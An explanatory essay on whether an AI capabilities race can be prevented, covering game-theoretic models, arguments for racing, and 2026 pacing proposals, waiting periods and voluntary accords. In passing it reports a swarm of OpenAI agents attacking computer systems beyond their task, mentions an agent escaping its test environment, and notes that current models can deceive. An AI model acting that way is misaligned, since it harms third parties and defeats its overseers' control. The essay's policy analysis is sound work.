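# Whether an AI capabilities race can be prevented, and what it costs to prepare for one that never comes

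## What an AI race is and what preventing one would mean

An AI race is a competition in which companies or governments speed up their work on artificial intelligence because they expect a rival to get ahead. The phrase usually refers to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rivals are usually the few companies that build those models, or the United States and China. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made dominance in that race its primary goal (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). Many people who build the technology call the competition dangerous because a developer in a hurry has less time to test its models.

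Whether anyone can prevent an AI capabilities race, or stop one that has begun, depends on what counts as a race. So does whether people waste money and political effort if they prepare for a race that never comes, or that comes in another form. Specialists do not agree on a definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of papers commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Its editors imposed no definition of "race", and the contributors did not settle on one. The editors also cite an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone.

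### Arms races and capabilities races

In international relations, an arms race is a competition in which states build up military strength in response to each other. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a definition that analysts can check against budgets. Two or more states must raise their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic causes. Each state's foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on the others', and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25.

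*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies this test to military AI. The United States and China arguably meet the criteria of rivalry and comparability, but military AI does not meet the one on spending. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. The defence analyst Paul Scharre later put the figure at roughly 1 percent in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

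Those figures rule out an arms race in Wallace's sense, but they are weaker evidence that armed forces are not hurrying. If AI takes 1 percent of a defence budget, doubling it in a year raises total spending by only 1 percent, which would barely change Wallace's measure. The spending figures are also uncertain. Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, reported that the Pentagon had asked for $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in its 2017 budget, more than double the later estimate for AI research alone. Armed forces can also compete on speed without competing on spending. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins".

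A larger difficulty is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and private firms do most of the investing, for commercial gain. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA points out that Britain and its naval rivals could count each other's battleships. Anyone comparing national strength in AI has to choose among research spending, business adoption, chip production and many other measures, and a careful selection can support almost any claim about who is ahead. Lewis prefers company revenue and market share, which measure business competition.

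"Capabilities race" describes most of this better. It means a competition in which each side speeds up its AI development because it expects a rival to get ahead, and it need not involve weapons or governments. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, uses "AI arms race" in this looser sense, for several parties competing to develop machine intelligence first. It also gives the standard reason for concern, which is that each party has an incentive to trade safety for speed if the winner gets the benefits while the whole world bears the risk.

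The looser definition has its own problem in that it depends on motive. From outside, a company that releases models quickly to please its customers looks much like one that does so because it fears a competitor. Observers could tell the two apart only if the competitor slowed down, by seeing whether the company slowed down too.

It is also unclear what would count as winning an AI race. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no endpoint comparable to the Moon landing in the space race, and that a leader cannot keep its distance anyway because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own, R1. The gap was still short at the end of 2026.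 On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone can download, 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Chinese developers may not even have the same goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as competing in other areas, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities.

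Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson concede that stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed out of rivals' reach for decades, because they depend on factories and on skills that nobody can copy from a paper. They also consider the best candidate for a finish line in AI, recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. The first developer to achieve this might see its lead compound. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, expecting diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let others catch up. Whether they are right matters because a compounding lead would make second place permanent and give every competitor a far stronger reason to hurry.

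### Developers and states

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and the other between two superpowers. He allows that there may be as few as two companies in the first race or as many as a dozen.

In December 2026 the main American AI developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists all five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, among the companies that met the White House's AI task force. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Among states, the contest is between the United States and China, although Segal adds in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that private labs increasingly rival nation-states in power and reach.

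The two levels need separate treatment because they have to be restrained in different ways. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* makes a comparison with financial markets, where high-speed automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, and every trader has to obey them. A government can impose similar rules on the AI companies in its territory, but because nobody can impose them on the United States and China, those two governments would have to set any limits on their contest themselves.

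Each level also affects the other. American companies and their lobbyists regularly cite China as a reason not to regulate them. Ferguson gives the example of Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder, which has raised more than $125 million in a year and warns that AI rules would give China superiority. Ferguson also expects that better relations between the superpowers would make the companies less cut-throat. That is plausible but far from certain, because five American firms chasing the same customers would have reasons to race each other even if China had no AI industry.

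### Why rivals may race against their own wishes

Three ideas from the study of conflict recur in arguments about AI. One is the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis defined in a 1978 article as the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. When those states respond, everyone may end up worse off. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a great advantage. The political scientist Charles Glaser adds that making a rival less secure is sometimes good policy, since it can deter an attack, and that the harm comes from the rival's response.

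Talk of a race may worsen the dilemma. Arbel and Tokson think the metaphor can create the rivalry it describes, because each government reads the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) offers some evidence of how this works. It compares what American officials, Chinese state media and online publics in both countries wrote about DeepSeek after R1 appeared. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips built to reduced specifications to satisfy US export controls. American officials took this as proof that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while the state news agency Xinhua said it proved that the blockade had failed and that sanctions push Chinese firms to innovate on their own. Both sides therefore used the same chips to justify further effort. But a comparison of texts cannot show that the talk caused the spending,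 since officials who had already decided to spend would have written much the same things.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape. Suppose two developers would both like more time for testing. Each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, because hurrying wins customers from a slow rival and keeps pace with a fast one. So both hurry, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back. Promises do not help, because each developer would do better to break them. Someone has to change the consequences, with a penalty for speed or a reward for restraint.

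The stag hunt looks similar but has a different solution. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer their share of the stag, but a hunter who suspects that the other will wander off will take the hare. In a race with these incentives, restraint is each side's best choice as long as it expects the other to hold back too. A reliable way for each side to check on the other (called "verification" in arms control) could create that confidence without any penalty for racing.

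The game that developers and governments are playing depends on the payoffs. These depend partly on how dangerous AI is, how much safety a slower pace adds, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. According to a 2023 essay in TIME, one party can hope to win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI, which "can make rushing the losing move". Someone who thinks a rushed system would probably destroy its makers will see a stag hunt, while someone who thinks the risk is small and the prize enormous will see a prisoner's dilemma, or simply a contest worth winning.

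### Four meanings of "prevent"

Preventing a race, in the most demanding sense, means keeping one from starting. This is possible only before the rivals begin to respond to each other.

Preventing a race can mean halting one already under way through a pause, which is a temporary stop to frontier development by one actor or by all. It can also mean pacing, which is deliberately slowing capability growth without halting it. Arbel and Tokson think pacing is among the options policymakers could see again if they dropped the race metaphor. In 2026, leaders of several AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down. Pacing restricts a developer less than a pause does, but it is harder to check, because an inspector can more easily tell whether a company has stopped training large models than whether it is training them at an agreed speed.

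In the weakest sense, preventing an AI race means leaving the pace of development alone and adding safeguards, such as testing, outside audits or limits on particular uses. For example, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would enforce standards that keep military systems recognisable as military. They think traditional arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems are so often identical that inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets.

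The same events can therefore count as success or failure. If every leading developer accepted outside auditors and carried on at full speed, that would mostly satisfy a supporter of safeguards but give a supporter of a pause nothing. A person who calls the race unstoppable may mean only that nobody can halt it, which doesn't rule out pacing or safeguards. People also disagree about whether slower is better. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, sees speed as the danger because it drives companies and countries to cut corners.

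### The warnings of 2015 to 2023

The early warnings about an AI race concerned weapons. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against a "military AI arms race" (Sauer 2016, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*). They believed humanity could still choose whether to start a global race or prevent one. A campaign was already arguing at the United Nations for a ban on autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision.

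Edward Moore Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, replied that AI research had been tied to defence from its early history and that an arms race was well under way. Geist added that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, because they do not choose or attack targets. Geist wanted researchers to manage the race by building a security culture, monitoring new weapons technology and opening informal diplomatic channels that might one day lead to arms control. In the terms above, Geist argued for safeguards because it was too late to stop the race from starting.

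Yet in 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said of an AI arms race that "we're not yet in it", and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* denied in 2021 that one existed. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Geist was looking at military applications and their history, while the 2021 essay looked at growth in spending.

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, 23 principles promoted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, treated the two kinds of race separately. One principle was that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Another, which Conn (2017) discusses in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The computer scientist Dan Weld told Conn that the arms race principle had no "operational form". He said that a race needs two sides, and that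 each would accuse the other while improving its own weapons. Events so far have supported his view. The institute reported in September 2026 that ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. By then both sides in the war in Ukraine were using drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

By 2023 the worry had moved to general-purpose models and the companies that make them. That March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. No leading developer announced a pause. The signatories could not assure any lab that the others would stop, or penalise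 one that carried on.

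## The case that the race cannot be stopped and should be won

Some people conclude from failures like the 2023 letter's that nobody should stop. The strongest form of their argument has four steps. Someone will build AGI, because many companies and at least two governments want it and no authority governs them all. The first to build it will gain a large economic and military advantage, perhaps a permanent one. A country that holds back will not prevent any of this and will only give a rival the advantage. The side with the better intentions should therefore build it first.

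Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this argument with some care in *Against racing to AGI* before rejecting it. In their reconstruction, the expected advantage comes from automation. If AGI can do most or all human labour, a country that controls large numbers of AGI systems could speed up its research and its economy enormously, then turn the wealth and technology into military strength. At the extreme, it would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for "complete world domination". Recursive self-improvement would make such a lead more likely.

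Two further arguments count against delay. AGI that does what its makers intend could cure diseases and raise incomes, so people would go without those benefits for as long as it is delayed. Safety researchers may also learn most from the most capable models, which they can study and use as research assistants. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

The last step can be argued from self-interest or on moral grounds. A government that cares only about its own security has reason to race if a rival's victory would threaten it. To claim that its own victory would benefit the whole world, it must also believe it would use a decisive advantage better than the rival would. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have argued along these lines, saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

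### Aschenbrenner and the White House

The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an influential early statement of the case. Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Aschenbrenner also called the control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved problem and warned that failure could be catastrophic, but saw this as a reason to be well ahead, because a developer with a healthy lead would have time to work on safety.

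Aschenbrenner also complained that American labs guard their work so badly that they are practically giving the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party. If rivals can easily copy the leading lab's work, somebody will build AGI even if that lab stops, but the lab also cannot expect to stay ahead for long, which weakens the case for trying to win. He proposes much tighter security, which he says would take an immense effort.

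*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) made winning the race official US policy. It opens with President Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. According to its introduction (reproduced in CNAS, 2025), whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that anyone who accepts the case for racing has two priorities: to avoid slowing their own side and to slow the rival. The plan addresses both, with sections on removing red tape and enforcing export controls on advanced chips.

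Trump kept to this position in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and other company leaders called for slower development. He told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later, after a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also preferred not to cooperate with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

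Trump and Aschenbrenner both want to win the race, but for different reasons. Trump compared the warnings about AI to "hoaxes", and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Trump's allies also dismiss them as overblown or self-serving. Aschenbrenner thinks that the danger is real and that a lead is the way to survive it. The difference matters because a leader who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to use any of the lead to reduce it.

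### Making the race safer without slowing it

In a milder version of this view, nobody can slow the race but governments can still make it safer. Zhang and Du (2026) accept in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* that labs and governments face a prisoner's dilemma over speed. Companies face a similar dilemma over disclosing failures, because everyone can learn from a company's report of an accident, but the company bears the expense and may show attackers where it is weak. Zhang and Du therefore propose cooperation on a narrow set of dangers. The US and Chinese governments can work to contain an AI-enabled cyber incident before it spreads through software and supply chains that both countries use, without having to trust each other, share models or slow down.

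The milder version of this case is most convincing where safety measures don't slow development. Two governments can warn each other about an AI agent that has escaped its test environment without either falling behind. But testing a model before release takes time, and there the milder version conflicts with the stronger one. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful models thirty days before their release. An earlier version had set ninety days, and Trump cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it began. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), he said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

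Some of Trump's officials lean towards the milder version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that companies should keep innovating while the government took charge of "maintaining safety". Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested an approval process for frontier models like the one for new drugs, according to The Daily Signal. Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures. AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Policy towards China is less consistent. The two governments agreed at the summit to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but within days Trump again rejected calls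 to work with China on AI safety.

### Five conditions for a failure of restraint

Failed appeals for restraint do not prove that restraint is impossible. In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, corrected and extended in November 2026), Dasdan offers a more general test, a set of five conditions under which a group will fail to cooperate even though all its members would gain from cooperating. He applies them to firms that use higher productivity to expand output instead of shortening hours, and then to AI, where he thinks all five plausibly hold.

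One condition is that there are several independent decision-makers, none of whom can solve the problem alone. AI clearly meets it. Dasdan counts a large and growing number of companies, universities, states and open-source communities, though he concedes that grouping them all together is a choice. Only a few companies can build a frontier model, and small groups coordinate more easily, so the condition is weaker at the frontier than his count suggests.

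Each developer must also choose between restraint and pressing ahead, and those who press ahead must harm the rest. The harm is clear, because an unsafe system can do damage far from the company that built it. The two-way choice is a simplification, since a developer can also slow down slightly or test for an extra month. Dasdan conjectures that developers who could choose any speed would still end up near full speed, as long as each increase in investment brought an advantage. He acknowledges that the outcomes of formal race models depend on their assumptions.

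The most important condition is dominance, which means that a developer does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do. Dasdan argues that a developer could capture the whole market by accelerating while rivals hold back, and risks elimination by holding back while rivals accelerate. The danger of being left behind is real, but a developer who fears a catastrophe might prefer to wait if everyone else were waiting, which would make the race a stag hunt, a type of assurance problem. Dasdan cites a formal model from RAND in which the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma under some assumptions and an assurance problem under others.

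Everyone must also be better off if all hold back than if all race. A government that expects to win may disagree, and Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot". Dasdan answers that a catastrophe would hit the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that a lead may not last. A short lead is also worth less, which weakens the case for winning. Dasdan admits that his answer holds only if catastrophe is likely and severe enough to outweigh the gains, which he does not try to estimate, and if the competitors take that risk seriously.

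The final condition is that enforcement is difficult. No world authority can punish a country that breaks an agreement on AI, and developers can copy software and conceal some training. AI meets this condition today, though not completely, because outsiders can partly observe the specialised chips and data centres needed to train the largest models.

Dasdan's central proof assumes only that each player does better by racing, whatever the others do (dominance), and that all of them would be better off if they all held back. If both assumptions hold and the game is played only once, universal racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no player could do better by changing course alone.

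Enforcement becomes important when the game repeats, because players can then punish a cheat by giving up restraint themselves. Let *G* be what a player gains by cheating for one round, and *v* what it loses in each later round once cooperation has collapsed. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, and ψ the chance that the others detect the cheating. If there are no false alarms, the threat is enough to deter each player when

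(1 − δ)*G* ≤ δψ*v*

If *G* and *v* are equal, the others need to detect only one cheat in nine when δ is 0.9, but every one when δ is 0.5. The threat of punishment works only if there are later rounds, however. Someone who could win permanent domination before the others reacted would have nothing to fear, so even fairly good inspections might not preserve an agreement.

The conditions can also change. Dasdan gives the example of deposit insurance, which removed depositors' reason to run on a bank, at least up to the insured limit. He also names evidence that would count against his analysis of AI, such as a verifiable voluntary pause of a year or more that included the major developers.

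### Whether the winner would dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that getting to AGI first would bring domination. A country whose AI was many generations ahead might overpower its rivals, but a lead of one generation probably would not be enough. Like Arbel and Tokson, they think diminishing returns may help followers catch up. A follower can also train its models on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A government that expected to lose might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

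They concede that rapid self-improvement could still open a very wide gap. But it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and in that case no country would dominate.

They also object that racing adds to the danger. They list five possible catastrophes: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls AGI, a preventive war by a rival that fears defeat, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual loss of human power to AI systems. Learning how to make AI do what its makers intend would directly prevent only the takeover. Racing leaves less time even for that, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. A test that reveals a dangerous model is also of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping.

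Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their argument as a series of payoffs for one of two rivals. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the added risk | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

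The added risk makes a race worse for both sides, but it does not change what either should do, because racing against a racer (1) still beats holding back alone (0). If domination is doubtful, racing and restraint tie against a rival that holds back, so racing is still at least as good whatever the rival does. Restraint is better only in the last row, and only for a player who expects the other to hold back too. The argument therefore depends on cooperation being achievable, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not assess how likely that is. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

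They think such certainty is unrealistic and, like Arbel and Tokson, warn that believing in a race can help start one. They argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, a claim that depends partly on what China is doing. The payoffs may also make racing look better than it is, because they leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory.

### What the winner would do next

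The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, accepts that the United States could well win and asks what would happen next. If it got AGI a year or two before China, the Chinese leadership would know that AGI was possible, know more about how to build it, and start an emergency programme. The United States could try to wreck that programme by hacking, or seek a ban on rival AGIs and enforce it with air strikes. It could also share the technology, or enjoy a year of very fast growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that a government would carry out the drastic options, and does not accept "ask the AGI" as a plan.

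Gwern's precedent is the atomic bomb. The United States built it to beat Hitler, though Germany turned out to have no serious rival project, and as a result the Soviet Union wanted one too. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once, which might have preserved the American monopoly, but that was never going to happen, and the monopoly ended after four years.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as the whole world consolidating around American technology, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, described the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware", according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, so this measures market share. A country can pursue market share without attacking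 anybody, but losing it would not threaten national survival. Competition for market share also lacks the finish line that Arbel and Tokson looked for, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not count it as a race. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council warned in response to the Action Plan that it would be hard to say when America had won.

Supporters can argue that a lead is worth having even if it falls well short of domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that progress in AI would bring substantial benefits, including against competitors. Dasdan adds that companies may be unable to give up even a small gain in efficiency if their competitors take it, and that a small difference in growth rates compounds into a large difference in wealth. This is a good reason to invest in chips, research and security, but a much weaker reason to accept a risk of catastrophe, which only a very large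 prize or the fear of a very large defeat could justify.

Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead gives developers time for safety work is a better answer to Gwern, because it gives the winner something useful to do. A developer two years ahead could spend six months on testing and still be ahead. But the leader has to be willing to use the time, and Trump accepted a shorter testing period to protect the lead. The lead may also be short. Raschka estimated a 93-day gap between the best proprietary models and the best downloadable Chinese one. Holding back each new American model for the ninety days of testing in the original order would use up almost all of that gap, although the companies could keep working on their next models during testing.

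## The case that leading developers can slow down together

Ninety days of testing would be much less of a disadvantage to an American developer if its competitors also had to wait. This is the reasoning behind pacing, which people at the leading American companies publicly took up in 2026, first employees and then chief executives. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed part of its work without waiting for anyone else. By early December the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, but no American law required any of them to slow down.

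### From a dropped promise to a White House accord

In February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A unilateral commitment applies whatever competitors do, but a company can instead promise to stop if the others stop. Lawfare, a site on law and security, quotes a market-leading developer that expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a promise requires nothing of a company until others slow down, so every developer can make it and continue at full speed.

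In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that a deliberate slowdown would be possible, but it does not ask anyone to slow down.

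One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it helps create "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A developer that wants more time has little reason to say so while it believes its competitors disagree. After July, each company knew that senior people at the others shared the worry, and knew that the others knew it too.

*How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's response to the statement, suggests that it might be good to start with domestic regulation, although the forecasting group had earlier proposed an international plan.

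On 12 September Amodei went further than the employees had, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some of Hugging Face's. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's essay.

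Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give a team of outsiders, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
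- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which was the easiest step for a company to take alone. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he points out that bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR.

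Amodei now wants a delay, though he thought one made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. He explained that models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. Current models can do both, which makes them worth studying. Amodei agrees with supporters of racing that safety researchers need capable models, but concludes that they now have them and are short of time. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

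On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Deadlines were set on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post reported that the five main American developers and Nvidia had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A public deadline makes it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but a company can meet all of these commitments without slowing down.

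### Five principles for a law

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from voluntary steps to legislation. His reason was that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. He suggested five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in turn:

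1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
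4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. One way to do this is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model may help to improve future ones.
5. The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Risk assessments and evaluators might slow a company a little by adding paperwork. The power to block models, the waiting period and the industry-wide limit would slow it directly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project supports the power to block models but expects officials and companies to dispute each decision, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. The group would still rather have the government make these disputed decisions than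 let the company that profits from the model decide unchallenged.

No law requires any of this. Anthropic's own measures rest on its word, and the Accord is voluntary. The binding rules on American developers come mostly from the states and concern disclosure more than speed. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, often critical of Anthropic, agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

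Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful. She thinks Republicans may cooperate because they have seen that inaction hurt them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

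### How much time the delays would buy

Anthropic took two steps without waiting for Congress. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on improving its successors. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It delayed mainly to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend.

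The AI Futures Project has estimated how long such measures would delay later milestones. The milestones in its model include an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, which comes later still.

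| Measure | Who has adopted it | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successors | Anthropic, as an experiment | About 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work and 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nobody; Amodei proposes it for a law | About 2 months for automated AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work; 126 days for superintelligence if the wait is 60 days |
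| Delay of at least six weeks to one pretraining run | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |

A waiting period on new models slows AI development because companies use each model to develop the next. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If companies must wait 60 days before using their newest model, their researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse, so each wait delays them by much less than 60 days. Over many models, these delays add up to more than 60 days.

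These figures are medians from very wide distributions and rest on favourable assumptions. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, and called this generous. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps it up for as long as AI is accelerating its own development, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If Anthropic waits alone, a competitor could reach the milestones first, and the world would gain less time than the company loses.

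The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that Anthropic would build six more generations of models before it could no longer stop them, and that nothing would happen during each 14-day wait. Six waits make 84 days, which Häggström considered inadequate almost beyond words. This is still more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock calculated, because research continues during the wait in their model.

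Gould and Bostock estimate that even the longer waiting period, 60 days, would add about four months, well short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. A law could allow a longer wait, since Amodei would let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up much of a company's lead. But Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure the AI Futures Project thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits, so the delay can hurt the company and still gain the public very little time. It may have been more useful as a chance to improve security. Amodei said that it let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more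 than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

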